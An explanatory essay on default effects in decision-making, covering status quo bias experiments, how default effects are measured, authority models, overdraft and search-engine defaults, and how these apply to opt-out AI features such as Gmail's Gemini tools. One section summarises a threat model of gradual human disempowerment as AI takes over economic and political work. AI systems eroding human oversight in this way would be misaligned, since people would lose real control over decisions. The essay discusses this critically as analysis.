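# Default effects and why AI suggestions tend to become decisions

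## What a default is and how its effect is measured

A default is the outcome that takes effect if a person does nothing. A new phone has a ringtone before its owner picks one, and many employers enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they object. The default setter is the person or organisation that chooses the default and the steps needed to leave it. Economists and psychologists have studied defaults since the 1980s because people often end up with the preset option more than their preferences would predict. The subject now also includes AI products, many of which draft answers, correct text or start working before the user has asked for anything.

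On 10 November 2026, Google began extending two Gmail features built on its Gemini AI models to all adults with a work or school account (Google, 2026). One puts a summary at the top of long email threads. The other, "Help me write", drafts a message from a short prompt. Both features are opt-out, meaning they are on by default and users can turn them off. An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on.

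Automation that runs unless the user opts out is the broadest form of AI default, because one setting covers everything the feature does afterwards. Pre-filled output affects a single answer by putting the AI's suggestion where the person's own answer would go. Google's draft replies in Gmail's AI Inbox come close to this, since the user starts from a finished reply instead of a blank page. An auto-applied edit is a change an AI system makes that stands unless someone undoes it. For example, Gmail's autocorrect replaces words as the user types, and according to Google, the user must click the underlined word and choose "Undo" to restore the original.

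If the user does nothing, the thread summary appears and the corrected word goes out with the email. A drafted reply isn't sent until the user presses "Send", so only its wording is a default.

A suggestion on the screen is not always a default. Gmail's Smart Compose displays a possible continuation of the user's sentence, but adds it to the message only if the user presses Tab, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. The feature itself is on by default, though, so it is opt-out while each suggestion is opt-in. With any AI product, it can help to identify which layer has the default.

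Leaving a default can also take more than a click. In *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, the technology journalist Ellis (2026) found no single switch for Gemini. The setting that removes it also removes Smart Compose, suggested quick replies and the tabs that sort incoming mail. Losses like these are part of the switching cost, which is the time, effort or risk of changing a default. Users may also keep a default through inattention. If they never consider the choice, they won't switch even when they would gain a lot from it.

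### The 1988 experiments

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reported the first experimental demonstration that people favour an option merely because it is already in place. The two economists gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked students to imagine an inheritance from a great-uncle and to choose among up to four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance was a sum of money. In the other versions, much of it was already in one of the investments, and students had to decide whether to leave it there. The question stated that switching would incur no significant tax or broker's fee. Each student answered only one version of a question, so the economists could compare how often students chose the same investment when it was the status quo, when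 there was no status quo, and when another investment was the status quo.

The results for four of the two-option questions give an idea of the range. Each percentage rests on between 20 and 48 students.

| Option (and its rival) | Chosen as the status quo | Chosen under neutral wording | Chosen with the rival as the status quo | First minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast job (West Coast job) | 80% | 74% | 21% | 59 points |
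| $115,000 bid ($125,000 bid) | 95% | 86% | 72% | 23 points |
| Moderate-risk shares (high-risk shares) | 63% | 60% | 44% | 19 points |
| Tan car (white car) | 40% | 56% | 52% | −12 points |

Most questions followed the pattern of the first three rows. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two equations to the whole set. If a share *n* of students chose an option under neutral wording, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* chose it when it was the status quo, and about 0.83*n* chose it when another option was the status quo. The gap between the two is 17 points regardless of the option's popularity. But the gain over neutral wording is 0.17(1 − *n*), which is largest for options that few people want. Making an option the status quo raises its share from 10% to about 25%, but from 80% to only about 83%.

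This pattern is called status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are beyond what their merits justify. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found strong support for the bias in three, including the investments and the jobs. The exception was car colour, which fits the odd result in the last row of the table.

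Unlike people facing a real default, students in the experiments had to tick a box to keep the status quo, just as they did to change it. No money was at stake. The 1988 figures therefore measure only how much more often students chose an option because it was the current one. A software default can also persist because finding the setting takes effort or because the user never thinks about it. Status quo bias is one possible cause of a default effect, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

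### The default effect and the keep rate

The default effect is the difference in how many people end up with an option when it is preset and when its alternative is preset, in percentage points. For two options, A and B:

default effect = P(A when A is preset) − P(A when B is preset)

P is the share of people who end up with A. The last column of the table above shows the result of the same subtraction, with the status quo as the preset option.

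Suppose an email provider tests automatic replies on two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 users. The feature is on by default for one group, and 900 people keep it on. It is off by default for the other group, and 250 people turn it on. The default effect is the difference between the shares of each group that end up with the feature on, which is 90% − 25% = 65 percentage points.

Because users were assigned to the groups at random, both results should hold for any similar 1,000 users. Of these, 250 would use automatic replies under either default, since that many turn them on when they start off. Another 100 would not use them under either default, since that many turn them off when they start on. The remaining 650 would keep whichever setting the provider chose.

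This breakdown assumes that presetting an option drives nobody away from it. Goldin and Reck (2018) call this assumption frame monotonicity in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. In their example, a company asks to use customers' data, and 40% agree under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. If the assumption holds, 40% would agree and 35% would refuse under either default, and the remaining 25% follow the default.

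Goldin and Reck call people who break the assumption "frame-defiers". A defier would turn automatic replies on if they were off by default and off if they were on, perhaps out of distrust of whatever a company has picked. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 users are defiers. The provider would still count 900 and 250, but there would be 700 followers, 200 people who always use the feature, 50 who never do and the 50 defiers. The counts allow at most 100 defiers, which would mean 750 followers. So without the assumption, the 65-point effect gives a minimum for the number of followers, and the true figure is between 650 and 750.

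The effect also doesn't show what the followers want. In the simple case without defiers, if we assume that people who would choose the same thing under either default prefer it, then between 250 and 900 of the 1,000 users want automatic replies, depending on what the 650 followers prefer. Goldin and Reck derive these limits in general form. The range is wide here because the default effect is large, and the larger the effect, the fewer people whose choices show what they want.

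The keep rate, the share of people who leave a default in place, is much easier to observe, but on its own it is weak evidence of a default effect. In the example, it is 90%. If 880 people instead of 250 had turned automatic replies on when they were off, the keep rate would still be 90%, but the default effect would be 2 points, and the provider's choice would have settled the outcome for only 20 people in 1,000. The 1988 data show a similar pattern. Of the students whose status quo was the $115,000 bid, 95% kept it, compared with 80% of those whose status quo was the East Coast job. Yet the effect was 23 points for the bid and 59 for the job, because most students preferred the lower bid anyway.

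Samuelson and Zeckhauser wrote that "status quo inertia is not itself evidence of status quo bias". In one of their exercises, students leased aircraft for an imaginary airline two years running, and 79% of one group and 86% of the other kept their first choice. The proper comparison was between students who faced an economic forecast in the first year and students who faced the same forecast in the second. With these small groups, it showed no statistically significant difference.

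Their study of health insurance at Harvard shows how data from outside the laboratory can help measure a default's effect. Only about 3% of employees changed plan in a typical year, which could reflect either inertia or satisfaction with their plans. New employees had no existing plan to keep, so their choices could serve as a comparison. Among staff aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross plan, against 12.4% of newcomers. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 50% and 24.7%. This comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment, because longer-serving and newer staff may differ in ways other than age, but it is far more informative than the low switching rate alone.

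The same caution applies to figures about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to internal Google data, 70% of users at business customers who tried "Help me write" took Gemini's suggestion. This figure may well reflect a useful product, but it does not measure a default effect, because these users had asked for a draft and the figure comes without a comparison group.

### Separating the suggestion from the default

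AI suggestions raise a further difficulty because they carry information. Even an ordinary default carries a little, since people may read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* calls this endorsement. A suggested diagnosis or a drafted paragraph carries much more, because it answers the user's question. A doctor who leaves a pre-filled diagnosis in place may have found it convincing, and might have typed the same diagnosis after reading it in a separate window.

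Measuring the default's effect separately from the suggestion's therefore requires three groups. The first answers with no suggestion, the second sees the AI suggestion beside an empty field, and the third finds the same suggestion already in the field. Suppose 30%, 55% and 75% of them, respectively, end up with the suggested answer (these numbers are also invented). The information in the suggestion accounts for 25 points and the pre-filling for another 20. An experimenter who ran only the first and third groups would see a 45-point difference and could easily attribute all of it to the default.

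The empty field is a form of active choice, a design with no default where the person must pick an option to go on. The 20 points therefore measure only the effect of having a preset answer rather than none, while the default effect defined above compares one preset option with another. The two measures can differ greatly. The East Coast job gained only 6 points over neutral wording when it was the status quo, but lost 53 when its rival was. To measure the default effect itself, the experimenter would need another group that sees the same AI suggestion but has a different answer preset in the field.

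Experiments on AI advice often vary whether people get the advice, or how good it is, but not the default, so they cannot show what pre-filling adds. For example, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compares people with and without AI advice. Advice sharply reduced their readiness to withhold judgement, whether or not money was at stake. Similarly, in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinicians labelled medical notes with no recommendations, standard recommendations, or a weakened set that left out the correct label in a quarter of the less trivial examples.

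*Think Before You Accept* (2026) comes closer, because all its student writers received AI suggestions but were given different ways to accept them. One group of 65 had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions separately, and another 65 also had to write a reason each time. A third group could accept suggestions in a batch, as most commercial writing tools allow. Designs like this keep the advice roughly constant while changing what a writer must do to accept it.

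Automation bias is following an automated system's output while discounting evidence against it. Because accepting a suggestion is not in itself a mistake, a researcher testing for this bias has to include cases where the output is wrong and the person could have noticed. The override rate, the share of recommendations that the human decision-maker rejects or changes, has the same weakness as the keep rate. A low override rate may mean that people are not checking the recommendations or that the recommendations are good.

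Researchers can measure how many outcomes depend on a default, but this does not settle who has authority over those outcomes. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In the email example, all 1,000 users have formal authority over automatic replies because any of them can change the setting, but for 650 of them the outcome depends on what the provider chose. People disagree about how much decision authority passes to the default setter when someone could have changed a default and did not. One view is that the provider has made the decision for the 650 users. Another is that they have kept it, since they remain free to change the setting. A third is that they have delegated it, often for good reasons.

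## The view that whoever sets the default makes the decision

On the first view, the provider decided for the 650 users in the automatic replies example because it compared the two outcomes and chose one, while they did nothing. Their right to change the setting matters little if the provider could predict that they wouldn't use it.

In *Smart Defaults*, Smith, Goldstein and Johnson (2009) made this case about marketing. They called some defaults "hidden persuaders", after Vance Packard's 1957 book on advertising. Buyers can guard against a sales pitch more easily than against an influence they don't notice. The paper says that when a firm manipulates people through a default, "the consumer cedes some independence of choice to the marketer".

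They took their idea of autonomy from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who defined it as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and accept or change them. By this definition, someone who prefers not to make small choices can be autonomous while others make them. In 2009, the three researchers still thought that manipulation through defaults reduced the autonomy of people who liked the convenience. The final version, *Choice without awareness* (2013), is more cautious. It argues that autonomy may survive if people stay with the default because leaving it takes effort, or because they correctly read it as a recommendation. Autonomy is reduced when a cognitive bias keeps them there, when leaving seems too costly, or when they don't know they have a choice. So even these critics would not say that the provider took the decision away from all 650 users.

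They also doubted that active choice would always be better, since people often have no settled preference to express. They proposed better defaults, which they called "smart defaults". *Ethically Deployed Defaults* reports that people who are told about a default still concentrate on reasons to choose it, although asking them to state a preference reduces the effect.

One case in the 2013 article shows that whoever sets a default can determine an outcome without meaning to. A large carmaker that let customers configure their orders online had inadvertently preset the cheapest option for every feature. Customers who saw no default systematically chose more expensive options, so the preset probably left both the company and the customers who saw it worse off. Because the carmaker set the default by accident, it's a stretch to say that it decided the outcome.

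### Why people with the right to decide approve what they are given

The economists Aghion and Tirole introduced the distinction between formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects. The projects look alike at first, and some would be very bad. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

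If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. She could refuse, but picking another project blindly might be far worse, and his favourite has some expected value for her too. Her expected payoff is:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *αB* − the cost of her effort

*B* is what the boss's favourite project is worth to her, and *α* is the fraction of *B* she expects from the subordinate's favourite. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't. This has probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that she is informed and *e* is the probability that he is. Suppose *e* is 0.9 and her formal authority stays the same. He effectively decides in 18% of cases if she is informed 80% of the time, and in 72% if she is informed only 20% of the time.

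The boss checks harder when she has more to gain from it. Being informed rather than uninformed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her. If *B* is 100 and *e* is 0.9, this is 55 when *α* is 0.5, but only 19 when *α* is 0.9. A boss therefore checks less when her subordinate is capable and wants much the same things as she does. She also checks less when she has many subordinates or little time. In a version of the model with a deadline, she approves proposals without looking at them if *α* is high enough.

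Aghion and Tirole wrote about companies, but a person reviewing AI drafts is in a similar position. If the drafts are usually good, checking each one has little value, so the better the system works, the faster real authority moves to its provider. The provider's interests still matter, because a user who has stopped checking will also miss the drafts that suit the provider better than the user.

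An opt-out feature most resembles a variant the economists call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the boss can stop him later with some effort. She overrules him only if the project is bad enough to justify that effort. If undoing an auto-applied edit takes two minutes, the user will leave in place every edit that does less than two minutes' worth of harm, even one they notice and dislike.

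The model only partly supports the view, though. The boss loses control, but she isn't necessarily worse off. Approving the proposal is her best option given what she knows, and she can even gain from checking less, because a subordinate who expects less interference works harder.

### Control over the alternative

Unlike Aghion and Tirole's boss, who lacks information, the voters in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) know exactly what they want but still don't get it. An agency that wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect.

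Suppose, using invented numbers, that the median voter wants to spend $50 million on schools and dislikes a budget $10 million too high as much as one $10 million too low. Other voters' preferences have the same shape around different ideal budgets. The agency can then pass any budget up to the point where the median voter would prefer the fallback.

| Fallback budget | Largest budget that passes |
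|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million |
| $40 million | $60 million |
| $20 million | $80 million |
| $0 | $100 million |

The worse the fallback, the more the agency gets. With a fallback of zero, it can spend twice what the median voter wants.

In the original model, the law fixes the fallback and the agency controls only the proposal. An agency that controlled both could do better. Suppose it wanted $80 million. If the law set the fallback at $40 million, the agency would have to settle for $60 million. If it could lower the fallback to $20 million, it would get the full $80 million.

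Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their idea on Oregon's school districts. State law tied each district's fallback to its spending in 1916, and in many districts the fallback was zero. Romer and Rosenthal expected those districts to spend more than districts with a high 1916 base, other things being equal.

In software, the equivalent of the fallback is what users have left after they refuse the default. In Gmail, a user who mildly dislikes Gemini may keep it to avoid losing the other features bundled with it. Google chooses both the bundle and what remains without it, while Romer and Rosenthal's agency could not choose both.

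This power depends on a take-it-or-leave-it choice. If a settings page offers an obvious, effortless slider from 0 to 100, a user whose ideal is 50 can move it to 50 wherever it starts. The model therefore supports the view where a company bundles features or limits the alternatives, but not where users can easily choose any setting.

### Control over the way out

In *When Nudges Fail*, the law professor Willis (2013) examined a default that regulators chose and banks opposed. Most US banks used to let customers overdraw their accounts with a debit card, at the bank's discretion, and charged them a fee for it. Under a rule that took effect in 2010, banks can't charge for overdrafts from cash withdrawals or one-off card payments unless the customer has agreed to the service. If the customer does nothing, the bank declines the payment and charges no fee.

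The banks had a lot to lose. In 2006, the median card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee $27, which amounted to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000% for someone who repaid after a week. Americans paid an estimated $20 billion in these fees in 2009. The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of overdraft fees of all kinds. Regulators wanted to protect such customers, and they chose a default because automatic enrolment had worked so well for pensions.

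Willis found that the new default had only limited effects because banks persuaded customers to give it up. Credit Slips' *When Nudges Fail* (2013), a short account of Willis's research, explains that banks made staying in the default more burdensome than leaving it. Willis concluded that a protective default is likely to fail when a firm has both a strong reason to oppose it and access to the customers, the choice is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want.

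This case counts against the idea that a default is powerful in itself. So does an experiment that Willis cites, in which opting out of the default was easy, free and obvious. Participants had to decide on the spot and had no reason to take the default as advice. The default had little or no effect on their choices.

Companies that want people to keep a default can make it harder to opt out. Willis mentions an airline website that hid the option to decline travel insurance in a drop-down menu. Internet Explorer 8 let advertisers track users by default, and anyone who objected had to opt out again every time they started the browser.

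The overdraft rule split the default setter's usual powers between regulators and banks. Regulators chose the default and required customers to take some action to leave it, but banks controlled much of what customers saw and did as they left. The view is therefore better stated as giving authority to whoever controls how people leave the default. But customers who gave up the protection did actively agree to something, so anyone who says the bank decided for them has to show that they were confused or under pressure, as Willis argues many were.

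### What default positions sell for

Companies pay a great deal for defaults. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), which takes the figure from a 2024 ruling in which a US district court found that Google was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. Google paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2021, according to the legal scholar Hovenkamp's *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (2024). About 70–80% of searches take place in browsers or apps where Google is the default.

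Hovenkamp infers that defaults must change what an appreciable number of people use, since otherwise the payments would make no sense. This is reasonable, but the price doesn't show how many people, because search advertising earns so much that even a small shift in users could justify a large payment. The payments may also serve other purposes. Hovenkamp considers whether they discourage Apple from building its own search engine, and the US Justice Department alleges that many of the contracts stop device makers from preinstalling rivals.

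Small effects on individuals can also add up, because search engines improve with use. In Hovenkamp's model, default status raises a search engine's share of users by *σ* / 2(*t* − *η*), if advertising stays the same. *σ* is the switching cost, *t* is the strength of users' tastes for one engine over another, and *η* is the benefit each engine gets from having more users. With *σ* at 0.1 and *t* at 1, default status adds 5 percentage points if engines don't improve with use (*η* = 0) and 10 points if *η* is 0.5. Paying for default status could therefore be rational even if few people are strongly attached to the default.

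When Allcott and colleagues required Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing, which is also direct evidence against treating the price as a measure of lost choice. The payments do show that influence over customers' searches is valuable and that device makers such as Apple can sell it. Hovenkamp thinks Apple's customers are unlikely to get cheaper devices in return.

### When human participation becomes nominal

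*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry about losing control from single decisions to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and because they depend on human work and thought. This dependence means they can't neglect people for long without failing.

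If AI takes over most of that work, the dependence weakens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Deliberate control weakens too, because people who earn less have less to spend and workers whom AI can replace gain little by striking. Companies that insist on close human oversight are likely to lose business to companies that hand more decisions to AI. The work may also become too fast and complex for people to supervise. In a milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain well off but have less and less say in economic decisions. They could keep every formal right they have now, including the right to overrule the systems.

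Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which isn't about software settings, depends on more than large default effects. It assumes that people will keep leaving decisions to AI as the stakes rise, even after some turn out badly. It also assumes that those who stop to check will lose out to competitors, and that regulators or rival companies won't correct the drift. Experiments on a single setting, or on AI features that a vendor switches on for everyone, can't establish any of these assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, adds that such scenarios explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted technological progress.

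The argument is also in some tension with the claim that whoever sets the default makes the decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist handing work to AI to be replaced because of competition. A manager who sets an AI system to act without approval may have had little choice, in which case the manager isn't really in control either.

### What would count against the view

A small default effect would count against the view most directly, because the setter would have decided little, however high the keep rate.

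The view would also be much weaker if people reliably changed the defaults that mattered to them, because whoever set the defaults would then decide only minor matters. To check this, researchers would need to know how much each person stood to lose by keeping the default, and whether people switched when that loss was greater than the effort of switching.

The view would also be in trouble if companies mostly preset what users already wanted for fear of losing them. Aghion and Tirole warn that the number of overruled proposals can similarly mislead, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A low override rate could then reflect the user's power. One test is whether companies change their defaults when users' preferences change, or when a competitor makes it easier to leave.

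Finally, the version of the view based on Willis's work has to make predictions. If a lasting default is taken to prove the power of whoever set it, and a failed one the power of whoever controls the way out, no result could count against the view. In the overdraft case, the prediction was that banks would get frequent overdrafters to give up their protection. If most had kept it despite the banks' efforts, control over the way out would have mattered much less than Willis thought.

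## The view that users keep the decision because they can change the setting

On this view, the 650 users who kept whichever setting the provider chose for automatic replies still made their own decision. Each of them could have changed it in a moment, so the provider only made an offer, which they accepted by keeping the setting. The argument doesn't cover defaults that are difficult or confusing to change, such as the tracking setting that Internet Explorer 8 restored every time it started. But when a default is easy to change, the argument implies that whoever sets it takes no authority from anyone, even if the default effect is large.

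### "Only a click away"

Google has long used this argument to defend its search business. According to Allcott and colleagues, its co-founder Larry Page claimed in 2012 that competition is "only a click away". When the US Justice Department sued in October 2020, Google replied that people use its search engine because they choose to, and that they can change their settings in seconds. Shortly before the 2023 trial, Google said the change takes two clicks in Apple's Safari browser on a Mac and four taps on an iPhone. It also conceded that default settings matter and said that was why it bid for them.

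DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, wrote in its post *Dear Google* that changing the default search engine on Android took more than 15 clicks, because Android had no single search setting for the whole device. Google's figure for Android was two taps, but those only removed its search box from the home screen.

Google's better evidence is that people have left defaults they disliked. Yahoo became the default search engine in the Firefox browser in 2014, and Google wrote in 2020 that most Americans promptly switched back to Google. By 2023, it claimed only that "many people" had. Google also points out that Microsoft presets Bing on Windows computers, yet the overwhelming majority of Microsoft's users search with Google. These cases suggest that people with a strong preference will act on it, but they are less informative about people with a weak one.

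Google's appeal against the 2024 ruling rests partly on a different claim, that there is no evidence its "customers" would have chosen a rival without the disputed contracts (brief quoted in MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). These customers seem to be Apple and Mozilla, which pick the default for their browsers. Even if Apple chose freely, this doesn't show that iPhone owners did. A brief by the law and economics centre ICLE (2026) argues that users themselves choose Google even where rivals are equally accessible.

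Many economists have found this argument persuasive. The Benton Institute's *The Default Choice, So Hard to Resist*, a summary of a 2011 press article, reports that most economists saw nothing anticompetitive in Google's default deals because rivals had their own websites and other ways to reach users. It also reports that most people never make the single click needed to switch.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Someone should leave a default if the gain from switching outweighs the effort. If switching takes almost no effort, staying shows that the person has at most a slight preference for the alternative.

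But if people pick what they prefer and switching takes no effort, it shouldn't matter which option is preset. Defenders of this view therefore have to explain a default effect of 65 points, and they usually answer that people learn something from the default.

### Reading a default as advice

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. When participants played the role of policymakers, those who were willing to donate their organs, and thought others ought to, were more likely to make donation the default. Participants who learned which default a policymaker had chosen thought that one who had made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to believe that people ought to donate.

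A default can therefore pass on the setter's opinion, and following it can be sensible for someone who knows less than the setter. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that default effects are at least partly a rational response to this information. If so, a person who follows a default is no more controlled by the setter than a patient who takes a doctor's advice is controlled by the doctor.

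*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, added a group for whom the policymaker had set no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes. They also thought that not enrolling people by default was closer to having no default than enrolling them by default was. If software users think the same way, they will take an AI feature that is already on as a recommendation, but they won't take one that is off as a warning.

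People who read defaults as advice can also reject them. Brown and Krishna (2004), in *The Skeptical Shopper*, asked people to imagine buying a computer online with either a 15-inch or a 19-inch monitor. In one version, the cheaper 15-inch monitor was standard and buyers could pay more for the larger one. In the other, the 19-inch monitor was standard and buyers could save money by switching. Shoppers who see the expensive model preset may conclude that the seller wants to sell them more than they need. Across two experiments, the size and direction of the default effect depended on whether people thought about the seller's motives and what they concluded. A default could even make people less likely to choose the preset option.

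### When the setter wants something else

In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013) tested whether people follow defaults less when the setter's interests differ from their own. They paid 288 people, mostly students in Bonn, to play a card game for 50 rounds. In each round, one player, the chooser, had to say whether a set of nine cards held more red or black cards, and earned 50 points for a correct answer. Another player, the default setter, received a hint that was right 80% of the time and then preset "red" or "black". The chooser saw two or five of the cards, and could accept the default or opt out and pick a colour.

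In one group, the setter earned points when the chooser was right. In another, the setter earned points only when the chooser answered red. In the mixed group, half the setters earned points the first way and half the second, and choosers didn't know which kind of setter they faced.

| What the setter was paid for | Defaults that matched the setter's hint | Defaults that choosers accepted |
|---|---|---|
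| A correct answer | 98% | 90% |
| Mixed group | 75% | 74% |
| A red answer | 56% | 58% |

The 58% in the last row overstates how much choosers trusted these setters, because someone who ignores a default that carries no information will still agree with it about half the time.

The mixed group shows how much reasoning a default can require. Suppose self-interested setters always preset red, and the others follow their hints. When red is correct, 90% of setters will preset red, made up of the half who always do and 80% of the other half. When black is correct, 60% will. Because red and black are equally likely at the start, a red default is right with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A black default can come only from a setter who wants the chooser to be right, so it is right 80% of the time. A chooser whose own cards are 69% reliable should therefore reject a red default that contradicts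 them but accept a black one.

Choosers came fairly close to this standard. Those with better information than the setter almost always opted out when the default contradicted their cards, but those with weaker information trusted defaults too much. In the mixed group, these less-informed choosers accepted 40–50% of the defaults that contradicted their cards, while the model predicted 20–30%. In the group where all the setters wanted red, they accepted about 20%, while the model predicted almost none. Choosers in that group whose information was nearly as good as the setter's would have done better by always trusting their own cards.

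These results are good evidence that people can follow a default while keeping their own judgement. Altmann and colleagues concluded that defaults are unlikely to distort decisions if people are well informed or think about the interests of whoever set the default.

### Distrust of software

Users might also discount an AI default because software produced it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The option to edit may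 therefore make users more willing to accept an AI system's output, even when they don't edit it.

Later work doesn't support the claim that people are generally averse to AI. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 163 studies and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need personal treatment. In the 2026 experiment on AI advice described earlier, people who received advice were far less willing to say "I don't know". As AI systems improve, distrust is therefore likely to protect users less, even if the provider's interests are no closer to theirs.

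### What the argument takes for granted

Choosers in the card game couldn't overlook the default, because they had to press a button to accept it. They knew how setters were paid, and they saw all nine cards after every round. Someone whose email program starts summarising messages may never open the settings page, and rarely finds out what the provider gains. Counting clicks measures the effort of switching, but not whether users know they can switch. In a Deccan Herald report on Google's trial, Brignull, who wrote a book on deceptive design, said that switching "requires awareness and effort".

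Knowing the setter's motives may not be enough either. *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, by Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, describes an experiment in which 817 people imagined renting a flat with optional energy-saving upgrades. The landlord said he wanted tenants to choose them, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. People chose 11.2 upgrades on average when the upgrades were included by default and 5.5 when they weren't. They chose about one fewer when the landlord wanted the tax break, which suggests they gave his request less weight. But the gap between the two defaults was not reliably smaller, so the default seems to have influenced them about as much.

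This is only a limited problem for the inference argument, because a landlord's tax break doesn't make an upgrade worse for the tenant, whereas a self-interested setter in the card game could cost the chooser money. In a related experiment by the same researchers, the default added 5.1 upgrades when they were environmentally friendly and 3.4 when they were premium amenities that mainly benefited the landlord. The difference fits the inference argument, but even the self-serving default had a large effect.

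In *Communicating Through Defaults* (2025), the published version of their work, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald report that people were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. This suggests that a default does more than advise. In a representative survey, they also found that consumers commonly think setters choose defaults strategically, so the extra influence is hard to explain by people not knowing that defaults serve a purpose.

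People can also read too much into a default. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes research on "default neglect", which found that people trying to influence others often fail to use defaults to do it. Similarly, the carmaker that preset its cheapest options did so by accident, so a customer who took them as expert advice would have been mistaken.

### Whether staying shows a preference

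Keeping a default shows a preference only if the user considered changing it. Suppose a share *w* of users would benefit on balance from switching, and a share *p* of them consider it. The keep rate is 1 − *wp*. A keep rate of 90% could mean that 10% of users would benefit and all of them switched, or that 50% would benefit but only a fifth of them considered it.

In the search engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing when they had to choose, so most of them had evidently not been staying with Google out of neglect. This strongly supports Google's claim that people use it because they want to. Among Bing users, 14% moved to Google, though the sample included few of them.

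Another group of Google users was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. They were free to switch back afterwards, but two months later 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42%, or about 19% of everyone who had switched, said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs were negligible and that about a third of users were persistently inattentive, so people can stay with a default they would rather leave even when changing it takes only a click.

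An earlier default can affect even a deliberate choice by limiting what people know about the alternatives. Another group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a search engine with no payment attached. Of the Google users who had switched, 33% chose to stay with Bing. In the exit survey, 66% of the people who had actively decided to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected. The 1.2% figure therefore reflects what Google users believed about Bing, which they had little reason to try while Google was the default.

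### Evidence that would tell against the view

A useful experiment would preset options at random and tell users that the presets were random, and so not advice. If users still ended up with an option far more often when it was preset, and changing it took one click, the argument that people keep defaults because they infer a recommendation would fail for them.

Companies could also test AI features that are already on by asking a random sample of users who had kept a feature for a month to choose between on and off, with neither option preselected. If about 1% turned it off, as with Google users in the search experiment, the keep rate would be a fair guide to what users believed they wanted. If 30% did, many users would have been keeping a feature they didn't want, and their ability to turn it off would be a poor reason to say they had decided to keep it.

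Defenders could reply that people who never look at a setting have chosen not to spend time on it. That may well be reasonable, but it suggests that they delegated the decision rather than made it.

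## The view that accepting a default is a reasonable way to delegate

On this view, many of the 650 followers in the automatic replies example let the provider choose for them, and that may have been reasonable. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* points out that phones come with preset wallpaper and brightness, and jobs with terms that neither side discussed. Someone who spent three minutes on each of 200 settings would need ten hours. A good default lets people spend that time on choices they care about more.

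The law professor Cass Sunstein has defended this view. In *Deciding by Default* (2013), he proposed that defaults should generally be what most people would choose if they were well informed. He preferred active choice where people's needs differ widely, or where they have reason to distrust whoever sets the default. *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) adds that requiring people to choose when they would rather not can be paternalistic. For example, a patient might want the doctor to pick between two similar drugs, and a form that requires an answer overrides that wish unless it has a "choose for me" button.

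Sunstein judges defaults mainly by the effort of deciding and the harm from mistakes. A default saves effort for everyone it suits but leaves some others with the wrong option. The title of his later article, *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)* (2017), is suitably hedged.

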